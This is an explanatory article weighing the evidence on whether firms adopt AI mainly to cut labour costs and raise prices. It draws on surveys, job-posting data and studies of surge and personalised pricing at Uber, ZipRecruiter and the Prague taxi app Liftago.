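# Cutting costs and raising prices with AI, and the harm done by automated decisions

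## What does it mean to say that AI is deployed to cut costs and raise prices?

Businesses and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to set prices, to do work that employees used to do, and to decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a medical treatment. Critics say that firms deploy AI mainly to spend less on labour and charge customers more, and that people whom automated systems wrongly turn away bear some of the resulting harm. Defenders answer that the total benefit from savings and better decisions justifies some errors. Both sides rely on a few economic ideas, and much of their disagreement arises because people say "saving" or "gain" without specifying whose.

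### The profit equation

A firm's profit on a product is its margin on each unit times the number of units it sells:

profit = (price − unit cost) × quantity

CORE Econ's textbook chapter *The firm and its customers* illustrates this with a breakfast cereal. Suppose the cereal costs $2 a pound to make. Demand estimates for a typical US city imply that, at $3 a pound, the maker would sell 25,000 pounds a week for a profit of $25,000. At $4.40, it would sell only about 14,000 pounds, but its profit would rise to roughly $34,000, the maximum possible given this demand. The *markup*, the ratio of a product's price to the cost of producing one more unit, would be 2.2 at that price.

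AI can raise profit by changing any term in the equation. If software cuts the cost per pound by 20 cents, the maker gains $2,800 a week with no change in price or sales. Better-targeted advertising can increase the quantity sold. A new or improved product can lead people to buy more or pay a higher price.

A cereal maker already charging $4.40 would lose money by charging everybody $4.60 for the same cereal, because the lost sales would outweigh the higher margin. AI can make a price rise profitable only by changing something else. It might reveal that the old price was too low, let the firm charge different buyers different amounts, or make rivals less likely to undercut it. These mechanisms are separate, so evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

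The argument about costs is mostly about *labour replacement*, which means having software do tasks that the firm used to pay people to do. For example, a dental practice might have a phone bot take the bookings that its receptionist used to take. Many technologies get more output from the same inputs, but economists reserve the word "automation" for those that let a firm use more capital and less labour, according to the White House's annual economic report (2024). *So-so automation* displaces workers while lowering costs or raising output only slightly. The stock example is supermarket self-checkout, where customers do the scanning that cashiers used to do.

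The equation is a little different for a platform, which earns money by keeping a share of what customers pay other sellers. This share is called the *take rate*. A delivery app that keeps $6 of a $20 order has a take rate of 30%, and it can earn more by raising that rate, even if the menu price doesn't change.

The equation leaves out fixed costs, including the cost of the AI. If the cereal maker uses AI to shrink its legal department, making one more pound of cereal costs the same as before. In the simple textbook account, the most profitable price therefore stays the same and the owners keep the saving.

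### Adding to the total and moving money

*Willingness to pay* is the most a buyer would pay for a product. *Consumer surplus* is buyers' willingness to pay minus what they actually pay. In Macmillan's *Consumer and Producer Surplus*, another textbook, a buyer named Alanna values a Frisbee at $11 and gets it for $6, so her surplus is $5. Sellers also have a surplus, which is the price they receive minus their cost. CORE Econ's *Supply and demand* adds the two surpluses to get the total surplus from trade.

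Suppose the Frisbee costs the seller $4, and the total surplus is $7, of which Alanna gets $5 and the seller $2. If AI cuts the cost to $3, the total rises to $8, which is a productivity gain whoever gets the extra dollar. Now suppose the cost stays at $4, but AI lets the seller guess how much Alanna wants the Frisbee and charge her $10 instead of $6. This is a transfer, because $4 moves from her to the seller and the total is still $7. A single system can do both, raising the total to $8 while Alanna's share drops to $1. The seller can then truthfully report a gain in efficiency even though Alanna is worse off. The same distinction applies to pay, where an employer may get more out of an hour of work or may just pay less for it.

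The two are not always easy to separate. A higher price for everyone drives away some buyers who would have paid more than the product cost to make, and the surplus from those sales is lost. Economists call this a deadweight loss. Individual prices can reduce this loss. Someone who values the Frisbee at $5 goes without when everyone is charged $6, but buys one if the seller can offer $5 to that person alone.

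So it matters which kind of pricing a critic means. *Dynamic pricing* means changing a price over time as supply and demand change, while charging everyone in the same place at the same moment the same price. When a taxi app raises its prices in a rainstorm, for example, every rider on the corner pays more. *Personalised pricing*, which critics call surveillance pricing, means using data about people to charge them different prices. The journalist David Dayen (2025) reports that hotel booking sites quoted one reporter $829 a night when he logged in from San Francisco, and over $500 less when he made his connection appear to come from Phoenix or Kansas City.

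AI billing software could make hospitals more productive by taking over administrative work and bringing costs down, but it could also transfer money to them by raising what they charge. American hospitals bill by code, and codes for more complex care bring in more money. Fortune (2026) describes a report by the insurer group BCBS in which heavier use of these codes added $22 million to maternity spending at the hospitals studied over three years, while hospitals were adopting AI for billing. That timing doesn't show that AI caused the increase, and insurers have an interest in blaming the coding because they pay the bills. One of the report's authors also said that labour and supplies still account for more of the rise in costs.

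### What people call AI in this debate

At least three kinds of software are called AI. The simplest follows rules written by a person, such as staying one cent below the cheapest rival or rejecting any applicant with an income under a set figure. Predictive models use past data to estimate things like how many travellers will book at each fare or how likely a borrower is to default. Language models are trained on huge amounts of text to write and answer questions. Agents are built on language models and carry out tasks over many steps, such as handling a refund from complaint to payment.

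Campaigners often treat these as the same thing. AI Now Institute's *Prohibiting Surveillance Prices and Wages* (2025), published with about a dozen advocacy groups and two law professors, covers predefined rules, optimisation models and AI predictions in one description of how firms set individual prices and pay. That may be sensible for a ban, since overcharging harms a shopper as much whether it comes from a crude rule or a clever model, but it makes evidence harder to weigh. Fetcherr, a pricing consultant to about half a dozen airlines, trains its models on prices, orders, competitors and the weather. Its results are not evidence of whether a chatbot can replace a call centre, or vice versa.

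### Where the claim comes from

The bluntest claim about pricing is in Dayen's article, where Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the anti-monopoly group American Economic Liberties Project, says of data-driven pricing, "That's why we're building all these data centers." The claim about labour is equally blunt and comes partly from AI's own backers. The research institute Data & Society (2026) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* article in which they argue that replacing a large share of white-collar jobs would more than repay the investment. These explanations conflict if each is meant as the main reason for building the data centres.

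Politicians have also taken up the labour half of this argument. Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff's *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025) estimates that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million US jobs within ten years. The staff got that figure by asking ChatGPT to predict, from government job descriptions, which tasks a machine could do. Because the figure is a chatbot's guess about what is technically possible, it is very weak evidence of what employers intend.

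AI Now Institute argues that a firm with enough data can find the highest price a customer will pay and the lowest wage a worker will accept, and keep the difference. The economist Daron Acemoglu had already connected prices and wages more carefully in his 2021 essay *Harms of AI*.

Acemoglu argues that a firm that can use data to predict each customer's willingness to pay can price closer to it, which moves consumer surplus to the firm. Rivals then have less reason to hold their own prices down, because the informed firm can tailor offers to keep its customers, making it less profitable to lure them away. In a short version of the essay for VoxEU, a policy site, Acemoglu calls the result an upward pressure on prices. Acemoglu adds that data about one person also reveals something about others who resemble or know that person, so keeping one's own data private is a weak defence, and companies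 end up with too much information.

The argument about labour depends on the difference between what a firm saves and what society saves. Suppose a clerk earns $20 an hour and could earn $12 in the next-best job, while software can do the clerk's work for $18. If the firm switches to the software, it saves $2 an hour and the clerk loses $8, so together they are $6 an hour worse off. Acemoglu calls such automation excessive. He adds that AI can also push wages down inefficiently, for instance when closer monitoring lets an employer pay less for the same work. In both the pricing and labour cases, part of the firm's gain is someone else's loss, which the firm has no reason to take into account.

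People who cite Acemoglu's *Harms of AI* tend to leave out its conditions. Acemoglu says only that the harms may follow if AI stays on "its current trajectory and remains unregulated", and he writes that there is "no conclusive evidence suggesting that these costs are imminent or substantial." He wrote this a year before ChatGPT came out. *Harms of AI* is a good theory of what could go wrong and why markets might not correct it, but it is not a substitute for measurements of prices or wages.

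### The reply from competition

The standard answer is that competition leads firms to pass savings on to customers. A firm with lower costs cuts its price to win business, and its rivals have to follow. CCIA, a technology trade association with an interest in the question, says "Consumers are the big winners". Chad Syverson, a University of Chicago economist with less at stake, makes the milder claim that productivity is one of the best predictors of the prices a business's customers pay and the wages its workers earn.

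How much of a saving arrives is a matter of *pass-through*, the share of a cost saving that reaches customers as lower prices. If a baker saves £1 a cake and takes 50p off the price, pass-through is 50%. RBB Economics' *Cost pass-through* (2014), a review for Britain's competition authority of the time, gives a formula for it. With constant unit costs, identical products and demand that falls in a straight line as price rises, the formula reduces to

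pass-through = 1 / (1 + θ)

where θ measures the lack of competition, from 0 in a perfectly competitive market to 1 for a monopoly. If a few identical firms compete by choosing how much to produce, θ is one divided by their number. So a monopolist passes on half of a saving, two firms pass on two thirds, four firms four fifths, and perfect competitors all of it. Even a monopolist gives something back, because each extra sale is now worth more to it. Demand that curves can push these figures up or down, sometimes past 100%.

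All of that applies to savings shared by the whole industry. When only one firm saves money, it usually passes less of the saving on to customers. In a perfectly competitive market it passes on none, because it still sells at the market price and keeps the difference. An early adopter of AI may therefore seem to prove the critics right, even though the defenders may turn out to be right about the same technology once every rival has it.

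Real shops are also slower to lower prices than to raise them. Research described by Kellogg Insight found that retail prices rose after 70% of wholesale price increases but fell after only 9% of decreases. RBB Economics reviewed a wider set of studies and concluded that this difference fades in the longer run.

*Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) compared the quarter of US industries that used AI most with the rest, across 61 private industries. In 2022 and 2023, the heavy users' prices grew about 2% a year more slowly than the others', relative to earlier trends, and labour's share of their costs fell. This is consistent both with the argument that competition keeps prices down and with the charge that firms use AI to cut labour. Highfill and Samuels, economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, say they have not shown causation.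 The two years of data also begin before ChatGPT, so they have little to do with language models and nothing to do with today's agents. Asia Business Daily's *AI May Boost Consumer Benefits Through Increased Entrepreneurship and Competition* covers an analysis with a similar pattern, in which the price gap between more and less exposed industries widened further in 2025. But that gap opened around 2021, amid supply-chain shocks, so something other than generative AI must have started it.

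Companies may not have had much savings to pass on yet. In Axios' *The messy interplay between AI, productivity and inflation* (2026), David Kelly, a strategist at JPMorgan Asset Management, thought it unlikely that most corporations had saved significantly by using the newest models by April of that year, and even less likely that they had shared any savings with consumers.

### Motive, main motive and net harm

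People who say that AI is "for" cutting costs and raising prices may mean any of three things, and they often switch between these meanings.

The weakest claim is that cutting costs and raising prices are among firms' motives for deploying AI. Given the profit equation, it would be strange if they were not, and a few company documents are enough to establish it. But the documents need careful reading. Fetcherr advertises an annual "revenue uplift" of over 10 percent, but revenue is price times quantity, so the uplift could come from fuller planes as well as higher fares. Dayen finds it hard to believe that companies would hire the most sophisticated engineers to work out how to reduce their revenues, but firms can also seek revenue through low prices. CORE Econ's chapter compares the supermarket chain Tesco, which made about 6% on each unit in the early 2010s, with Apple, which kept around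 half the price of an iPhone, though both sought profit.

The claim that firms use AI *mainly* to cut costs and raise prices is a comparison with their other motives, so quotations from sales pitches cannot settle it, however many there are. Settling it requires evidence of what else firms want from AI, such as better products or faster work, how they rank these aims, and where they spend the money.

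The claim of net harm is also distinct, and it depends little on motive. A greedy firm with strong competitors can leave its customers better off, and a well-meaning public agency can ruin someone with a bad decision. Supporting the claim requires evidence of what prices, wages and jobs would have been without AI, as well as evidence about errors. An *automated decision* is a decision about a person made by software, or by a person who in practice follows its output, such as a bank clerk who declines every applicant the software flags. A *wrongful refusal* is a decision that denies someone something they were entitled to or qualified for, such as a loan refused because the software confused a sound borrower with a namesake who had defaulted.

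Economists usually add up the gains and losses from a change with the *Kaldor-Hicks test*. A change passes if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. For example, a bypass that is worth $10 million to drivers and costs the shopkeepers on the old road $2 million passes, even if the shopkeepers are never compensated.

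## Are cost-cutting and price-raising the main reasons firms adopt AI?

When researchers ask executives why their firms use AI, most say they want to improve how work gets done. Fewer mention spending less on staff. The most detailed official evidence comes from a survey that the European Central Bank (ECB) and the European Commission ran in December 2025. Interviewers asked senior executives at 3,268 euro-area firms that use AI for "the two main reasons your firm is using AI technologies", and offered five to choose from. Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, in *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, give the results:

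| Reason for using AI | Share |
|---|---|
| Improve core processes | 33% |
| Improve non-core processes, such as administration | 28% |
| Reduce personnel costs | 15% |
| Support research or innovation | 13% |
| Expand the range of products or services | 10% |

Ferrando and colleagues describe these as shares of firms. But they add up to 99% even though each firm could give two reasons, so they look more like shares of answers. If so, and if nearly every firm gave two reasons, close to 30% of firms named personnel costs, about twice the 15% reported in press coverage such as Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe, ECB study finds* (2026). The share for personnel costs also varies by industry, from 21% in retail and wholesale trade to 9% in information technology and research.

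American finance chiefs rank their aims in a similar order. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked those whose firms had invested in AI to rate possible motives from 0 (not at all important) to 4 (extremely important). Improving production efficiency averaged 2.9, labour productivity 2.7, developing better products 2.3 and reducing labour costs 2.0.

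De Lima, Johnston and Malin, analysts at the data company S&P Global, concluded in 2026 that firms' primary aim in adopting AI was to raise productivity rather than deliberately cut staff. They based this on a special survey for the Purchasing Managers' Index, S&P's regular poll of businesses. In a separate S&P poll, 64% of respondents named process efficiency as an objective, 59% employee productivity and 24% headcount reduction. De Lima and colleagues don't report the number of respondents or the wording of the questions, so their figures deserve less weight than the ECB's.

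### What "productivity" can mean

Labour productivity is output per worker. Suppose ten clerks in an insurance office process 1,000 claims a week, or 100 each. With AI, the same ten might process 1,250, or the office might lay off two and have the other eight process the original 1,000. Productivity rises to 125 claims per clerk either way, so a manager planning either change could truthfully say the aim was productivity.

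Baslandze and colleagues' questionnaire defined improving labour productivity as "increasing revenue per worker or output per worker". Revenue per worker also rises if a firm charges more and keeps most of its customers. Firms that chose this popular answer could therefore have meant cutting costs, raising prices or both, as critics accuse them of doing.

Figures from Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, allow a rough estimate of how much of the expected gain comes from employing fewer people. Their survey drew replies from nearly 6,000 chief executives and senior finance managers in four countries, according to American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over three years, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. For small changes,

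productivity growth ≈ output growth − employment growth

so about half of the gain they expect comes from producing more and about half from employing fewer people. De Lima and colleagues also expect that productivity gains will eventually reduce firms' reliance on labour, even where job cuts are not an explicit objective.

Still, not every mention of productivity or better processes should be read as a euphemism for job cuts. The ECB's options referred to "quality or efficiency", which could mean fewer billing errors or faster repairs. According to Cyprus Mail, firms that said they used AI mainly to cut labour costs tended to hire less and lay off more people, but AI users as a whole did not show this pattern. If the other firms had also meant job cuts, they should have done the same.

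### Expecting job cuts and wanting them

A survey by Mercer, a consultancy that advises employers on their workforces, seems to support the opposite view. NDTV's *99% of CEOs expect AI to lead to job losses* reports that 99% of the executives surveyed expected AI to lead to at least some job losses within two years. The headline calls them CEOs, but they were 825 "C-suite" leaders, a term that also covers finance chiefs and other top managers. Mercer's *Investors say companies combining human and AI capabilities gain a competitive advantage* (2026) says the whole survey covered nearly 12,000 people, but the rest were human resources leaders, investors and employees.

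The wording was also very easy to agree with. Marsh's *Global Talent Trends 2026* (2026), the report from Mercer's parent company, gives the wording as "at least some headcount reduction in the next two years". An executive with 50,000 staff who expected to cut one job could agree. In the same survey, 65% of executives expected AI to lead them to redeploy or retrain between 11% and 30% of their workforce, which is more informative because it includes a quantity.

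Expecting a result is also different from seeking it. A firm that moves to a bigger office may expect some staff to quit over the longer commute, but that is not why it moved. Other surveys also find much lower expectations. RTÉ reports that just over a quarter of German firms told the Ifo Institute, a research body, that they expected AI to lead to job cuts within five years. Ifo asked about a longer period than Mercer did, which should have produced a higher figure, so the gap probably comes from whom each organization asked and how it worded the question.

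Plans are better evidence of intent than forecasts. Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived* reports that 43% of chief executives surveyed by the consultancy Oliver Wyman in 2026 planned to reduce junior roles, up from 17% a year earlier. But companies reporting stronger returns from AI were somewhat more likely to shift towards junior workers, so reducing junior roles is not the only way firms hope to profit from AI.

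The reasons firms give for adopting AI can also be a poor guide to what happens later. Highfill and Samuels, in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, compared the motives that early adopters gave the US Census Bureau in 2019 with later industry data on output, inputs and productivity. They often found no clear link, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, although the data were too coarse to rule one out.

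### What firms hire for

Neither the ECB's list of reasons nor the American one included charging higher prices, so we can't tell from the answers how many firms want to. Ferrando and colleagues report that the 7% of euro-area firms that make significant use of AI expected their selling prices over the next year to be about 0.85 percentage points higher, relative to non-users. The researchers suggest that this may reflect the cost of the AI, better products or a change in the firms' market position. Of these, only a stronger market position would fit the critics' account.

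Job adverts show more directly how much effort firms put into AI pricing. In *The rise of AI pricing*, Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied about 339 million US job postings from 2010 to early 2024. Their data, from the company Lightcast, cover nearly all online postings, which are about 60–70% of all US postings. They counted a posting as an AI pricing job if it required AI skills, such as machine learning or natural language processing, and included the word "pricing" in its title, skill requirements or job description.

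They found 1,614,194 AI postings, of which 24,461 (about 1.5%) were for AI pricing. Pricing comes up in about 0.8% of all postings, so AI jobs are roughly twice as likely as jobs in general to involve it, but the great majority of AI hiring is for something else.

AI's share of pricing jobs rose more than tenfold between 2010 and early 2024, from 0.12% to 1.34%, after peaking at 1.61% in 2021. Firms were hiring more AI specialists for pricing largely because they were hiring more of them in general. AI jobs of every kind grew from about 0.1% of all postings in 2010 to a peak of about 0.75% in 2022, and pricing's share of AI jobs stayed fairly stable.

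Over the same period, pricing jobs of all kinds fell from 0.93% to 0.59% of postings. Adams and colleagues take this as a sign that AI was displacing conventional pricing staff. If they are right, some firms may adopt AI pricing partly to employ fewer analysts.

Adams and colleagues also matched the postings to the accounts of 4,695 US public companies. They compared the rise in AI's share of each company's pricing jobs between 2010 and 2023 with the company's growth over the same period. For each extra percentage point that the share rose, sales grew by about 1.1% more, employment by 0.9% more and markups by 0.26% more. They measured markups roughly, as sales divided by the cost of goods sold.

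These are correlations, and larger and more productive companies were more likely to adopt AI pricing. Adams and colleagues adjust for size, productivity and research spending in 2010, but a company that hires AI pricing specialists is probably modernising in other ways too. A markup can also rise because costs fall.

The link with markups is also small. AI's share of pricing job postings averaged only about 1% across these companies, and even if the link were entirely causal, AI pricing would have raised the average company's markup by about 0.25%. Adams and colleagues found a clear link with markups only among medium-sized companies. Large companies had the strongest link with sales and employment growth, but no detectable link with markups. This is at least as consistent with companies using better demand estimates to sell more as with companies using them to raise markups.

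The method misses some AI pricing, because a firm can move its existing AI staff onto the task without advertising. For example, Uber automated its surge pricing around 2012 using engineers from outside pricing, and its first AI pricing adverts date from 2013. Firms can also buy the software, so a grocer that uses Instacart's or an airline that hires Fetcherr needn't advertise for anyone. The vendor's own adverts count towards the national total if it recruits in the US, but they can understate how widely its software is used, because a few engineers can set prices for many clients. The method can also overcount, since an advertised job may go unfilled and the search would also pick up a bank's advert for someone to price bonds with machine learning.

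### What firms buy and what they tell investors

In a follow-up with 183 responses, Baslandze and colleagues found that large American firms expected to put 55% of their 2026 AI spending into subscriptions, services and training, and small firms 64%. Firms could use these for almost any purpose, so it helps to know where people use the tools. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) uses US Census Bureau survey data to show that, among firms using AI in their business functions, 52% use it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in IT. Sales and marketing may include some pricing, but also includes writing adverts and answering customers. Two thirds of AI users rely on it only to help people with tasks.

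What companies tell investors can differ from what they tell the public. Adams and colleagues describe how Uber used to explain its surge pricing openly. After a 2019 post about its use of behavioural science, it stopped discussing pricing in public posts, while AI's share of its pricing adverts stayed high. In 2024 its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, acknowledged on an earnings call that Uber used behavioural pricing. This is good evidence of what Uber was doing, but we can't tell from one company how common the practice is.

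Announcements of job cuts can overstate the role of saving labour in firms' decisions to adopt AI, while answers about "productivity" can understate it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has warned of "AI washing", in which companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. Tom's Hardware points out that a company that cites automation may also have hired too many people during the pandemic or be facing weak demand. Talk of AI can make such a layoff sound like progress to shareholders.

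### Fear of falling behind

Some firms adopt AI because their rivals do. Chaloupka, Lalinský and Lopez-Garcia (2026), in *What separates firms that use AI intensively from firms that don't?*, compared euro-area firms that use AI intensively with those that use it less. A firm was about 1.9 percentage points more likely to be an intensive user for each additional 10 percentage points of its peers it believed were investing in AI. They also found that firms in the early stages of adoption often cite lower costs and efficiency, while intensive users more often mention growth, research and new products.

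The ECB survey also tested this with an experiment. Firms underestimated the share of similar firms investing in AI by about 18 percentage points on average. Researchers told a randomly chosen half of the firms the real figure. Those firms then planned to put nearly 2 percentage points more of their total investment into AI than the others, a substantial difference given that the average share was 9%.

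Because the information went to randomly chosen firms, the experiment shows that news about rivals causes firms to change their investment plans. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that fear of missing out may be one reason. But firms might also have reasoned that AI was probably useful if so many rivals were buying it. The motive of keeping up with rivals also overlaps with cost-cutting, since a firm may worry that AI will let a rival undercut its prices.

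### Which version of the claim survives

Firms do adopt AI partly to spend less on labour. This motive is more common than some survey headlines suggest, because part of what executives call productivity is employing fewer people. It is also stronger in big firms. Finance chiefs at American firms with at least 500 employees rated reducing labour costs 2.3 out of 4 on average, compared with 1.9 at smaller firms. A simple average across firms therefore understates how many workers have an employer with this aim.

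Whether cost-cutting is the main reason depends on how broadly one defines it. Reducing personnel costs made up only 15% of the ECB answers. Adding every improvement to core and non-core processes brings the total to 76%, but that would include a clinic using AI to lose fewer test results, which isn't what critics mean by cost-cutting.

The evidence does not support the claim that firms adopt AI mainly to raise prices. AI pricing jobs would have to be 33 times as common to make up half of AI job postings. But some companies, including Fetcherr, advertise their AI products as a way to raise revenue, and a few specialists can set prices for millions of customers. AI pricing can therefore matter a great deal to customers even if it is a minor reason for adopting AI across the economy.

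## Do prices set by AI leave customers paying more?

AI pricing sometimes leaves customers paying more, and the same software can raise one customer's bill while lowering another's. In the studies so far, customers lose most when a firm learns from its data that it could have charged everybody more, or when a platform starts setting prices that competing sellers used to set. Charging people different prices costs customers less in total than either of these, although some customers lose a lot. Despite the complaints about surge pricing, it seems to have left Uber's riders better off.

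### How pricing software works

To choose a price, a firm needs to know how many people would buy at each price it might charge, but its sales records can be misleading. If a shop raises umbrella prices whenever it rains, its records will show more umbrellas sold at the higher price, and software trained on those records could wrongly predict that raising prices attracts buyers.

Firms can get round this by experimenting. They show different prices to randomly chosen customers at the same time, so that any large difference in sales must come from the price. Suppose a shop sells crackers that cost it $3 a box. It shows 1,000 shoppers a price of $4, and 200 of them buy a box. It shows another 1,000 a price of $4.40, and 190 buy. The price was 10% higher and sales were 5% lower. Economists express this as the *price elasticity* of demand:

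price elasticity = percentage change in quantity sold / percentage change in price

For the crackers it is −0.5. Profit per 1,000 shoppers rises from $200 to $266, so the software recommends the higher price.

Now suppose the shop runs the same test on a pasta sauce with the same price and cost, and sales fall from 200 jars to 120. The elasticity is −4, and profit falls to $168. The shop should try a lower price instead. If it sells 360 jars at $3.60, its profit rises to $216. Software that only maximises profit can therefore make some products cheaper.

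The shop then charges the new prices, adds the resulting sales to its data and repeats the process. Dynamic pricing also uses current conditions, such as the number of free drivers nearby, and recalculates prices more often. Personalised pricing also uses information about the buyer. None of this requires a language model, and the systems that economists have studied most closely don't use one.

### Surge pricing

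The best evidence on dynamic pricing comes from Uber, which raises fares where and when drivers are scarce. *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* (Castillo, 2025) uses Uber's data to estimate what would happen if the company had to charge the same rates at all times and places.

Castillo's October 2020 draft of the paper describes the system as it worked in Houston in spring 2017. Each fare was a base fare, which depended on the trip's expected distance and duration, times a surge multiplier. Software updated the multiplier every two minutes for each of 1,681 areas in central Houston, all about 400 metres across. About 78% of riders who opened the app saw a multiplier of 1, meaning no surcharge.

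Castillo could not observe Houston without surge pricing, so the comparison relies on a model of the market. In the model, people decide whether to open the app, then see the fare and waiting time and decide whether to request a trip. Drivers decide when to work and where to go between trips. A matching rule sends a nearby driver to each rider.

Castillo estimated how riders react to prices by using the software's rounding of the multiplier. Two riders in nearly identical conditions could see different fares because one multiplier was rounded up and the other down. In the short run, a 10% higher fare reduced requests by only about 2%.

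Castillo then ran the model with a single multiplier for the whole city and week. Surge pricing raised the total surplus by 2.15% of gross revenue compared with that single multiplier. For every $100 of fares, riders gained $3.57, while drivers lost 98 cents and Uber lost 50 cents of current profit. These amounts add up to a few cents less than the $2.15 total, and the difference is probably tax revenue, which the draft counted separately. Riders at every income level gained.

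Riders gain partly because surge pricing gives scarce cars to the people who want them most. Suppose one car is free and the normal fare is $10. Ana would pay $40 to catch a flight, and Ben would pay $12 to avoid a walk. With a flat fare, the car goes to whoever happens to be closer. If each is equally likely to be closer, the average surplus is $16, halfway between Ana's $30 and Ben's $2. If the fare surges to $15, Ben walks and Ana gets a surplus of $25. Their combined surplus is higher at the surge fare, although Ben does worse.

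Riders also save time. When a flat fare is too low for a busy evening, requests use up all the nearby drivers, and the app has to send others from further away. They take longer to reach their passengers, which leaves even fewer drivers free. Uber could prevent this with a flat fare only by charging more all the time, whereas surge pricing lets it charge more just when drivers are scarce, so the average fare is lower. That lower average is also the main reason drivers and Uber lose from surge pricing.

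Drivers who work long hours, especially women, lose the most. In *Does surge pricing really help ride-sharing drivers earn more?*, Tang reports a similar pattern in two Chinese cities. Surge pricing cut full-time drivers' weekly earnings by 7.8% and raised part-timers' by 21.3%, because the part-timers worked more hours and took a larger share of the trips.

Castillo's finding that riders gain is more certain than the size of their gain. The estimated total gain was 3.53% of gross revenue in the January 2020 draft, 1.59% in the October draft and 2.15% in the published paper. Riders gained in all three versions, but the estimates ranged from 3.57% to 6.97%.

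A bigger doubt is whether the result would hold for a company with different aims. According to the October draft, Uber's overall price level in 2017 was far below what would have maximised its short-run profit, and almost exactly what was best for riders. Castillo assumed there that Uber would also choose the best level for riders if it had to charge a flat rate. That was plausible for a company that was losing money to win customers. Another company could use the same software to raise fares across the board, and we can't tell from Castillo's figures how riders would do then. Uber was also the only ride-hailing app in Houston at the time, so the study can't show how competition would change the result.

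### Different prices for different people

With surge pricing, everyone in the same place at the same moment sees the same multiplier. Personalised pricing can set a different price for each customer. Suppose five people would pay $10, $8, $6, $4 and $2 for a product that costs $1 to make.

If the seller has to pick one price, the most profitable is $6. Three people buy at that price, and the seller makes $5 on each, for a profit of $15. A price of $8 would bring in a profit of $14, and a price of $4 would bring in $12. If the seller can identify the two buyers willing to pay the most, it makes more by charging them $8 and everyone else $4. If it knows the most each person would pay, it charges each person that amount.

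| Buyer's willingness to pay | One price | Two prices | A price for each buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | pays $6 | pays $8 | pays $10 |
| $8 | pays $6 | pays $8 | pays $8 |
| $6 | pays $6 | pays $4 | pays $6 |
| $4 | doesn't buy | pays $4 | pays $4 |
| $2 | doesn't buy | doesn't buy | pays $2 |
| **Consumer surplus** | $6 | $4 | $0 |
| **Profit** | $15 | $20 | $25 |
| **Total surplus** | $21 | $24 | $25 |

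Moving from one price to two costs the top two buyers $2 each. The $6 buyer gains $2. The $4 buyer now gets the product but pays exactly what it is worth to them, so they are no better off. The seller gains $5: $2 from the buyers as a group and $3 from the extra sale.

With a price for each buyer, the $10 buyer loses the last $2 of surplus, and the $6 buyer loses the $2 of surplus that the lower price had provided. The $2 buyer gets the product for the first time but pays the full $2 that it is worth to them. This is the most efficient of the three outcomes, because everyone who values the product above its cost gets one, but it is also the worst for customers, who keep no surplus.

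The average price paid is $6 in all three cases, even though consumer surplus falls from $6 to nothing. Average prices therefore can't show whether personalised pricing has hurt customers.

Personalised pricing doesn't have to hurt anyone, though. Suppose the seller can use its data only to identify the two people who would pay least. It would then keep charging the other three $6 and offer those two a price of $4. Profit rises to $18, one more person buys, and consumer surplus stays at $6. The effect on customers depends on how the data divide them up as well as how much data the seller has.

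No real seller knows exactly what each buyer would pay. If a seller asks for $10 from someone who would pay only $9.50, it loses the whole sale by trying to get another 50 cents. CCIA argues that many stores therefore price below their best guess, which leaves the customer with some surplus. Experiments can measure how much surplus customers keep in practice.

### An experiment at ZipRecruiter

ZipRecruiter, a website where employers pay to advertise jobs, let two economists experiment with its prices. In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2022) first quoted random monthly prices to new business customers. They used the results to train a machine-learning model to predict how customers would respond to each price, based on characteristics such as their size and the benefits they offered employees. In a second experiment, they tested the model's recommended prices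 on other new customers.

ZipRecruiter had been charging $99 a month. According to a model, the most profitable single price was $327, which would raise profit by 55%. Personalised prices would raise profit by a further 19%. Customers as a group would be worse off than if everyone paid $327, but more than 60% of them would be better off because they would pay less than that. These customers tended to be smaller firms.

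That comparison makes personalised pricing look better for customers than it was. A customer with a personal price of $250 counts as better off, even though it would have paid $99 before the experiment. Shortly after the first experiment, ZipRecruiter raised its standard price to $249, because the experiment had shown that most customers would accept a higher price. So its customers did end up paying more, and the company didn't need to know anything about them individually to raise the price.

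Dubé and Misra also simulated legal limits on which data ZipRecruiter could use. Customers did worse under every personalised scheme than under the best single price. Some limits left them even worse off than no limits, because cruder groupings can divide customers in ways that suit the seller better. A privacy rule could therefore unintentionally raise some people's prices.

ZipRecruiter sells to businesses, and other companies may gain much less from personalising prices. Dubé and Misra cite an earlier estimate that tailoring prices to customers' demographics could have raised Netflix's profit by only 0.8%. They also say that nobody knows how common personalised pricing is.

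### Personalised taxi fares in Prague

The best evidence on ordinary consumers comes from Liftago, a taxi app in Prague. When someone requests a ride, nearby drivers bid, and the rider chooses among offers with different prices and waiting times. Liftago keeps 10% of the fare. *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time* (Buchholz, Doval and colleagues, 2025) used 1.9 million requests to estimate how much individual riders cared about price and waiting. On average, riders valued an hour of their time at about $13, but the most impatient quarter valued it about 3.5 times as highly as the least impatient quarter.

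Buchholz and colleagues then simulated what would happen if Liftago set prices itself instead of using the auction. They looked first at uniform pricing, which ignores who the rider is, and then at personalised pricing based on each rider's past choices. Liftago never tried either.

Uniform pricing would cut riders' total surplus by 36% compared with the auction. Fares would rise, and riders would turn down every offer on 49% of requests, up from 36%. Drivers' profits would fall by 74%, while Liftago's would nearly triple. Personalised pricing would then reduce riders' surplus by another 2.5%, leaving it about 38% below its level in the auction.

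Nearly all of the harm to riders in this simulation therefore comes from Liftago using its power to set prices, and little comes from it knowing more about individual riders. Compared with uniform pricing, personalised pricing would raise the total surplus by 5.2%, because Liftago could offer lower fares to people who would otherwise turn down the ride. It would also raise drivers' profits by about 11%.

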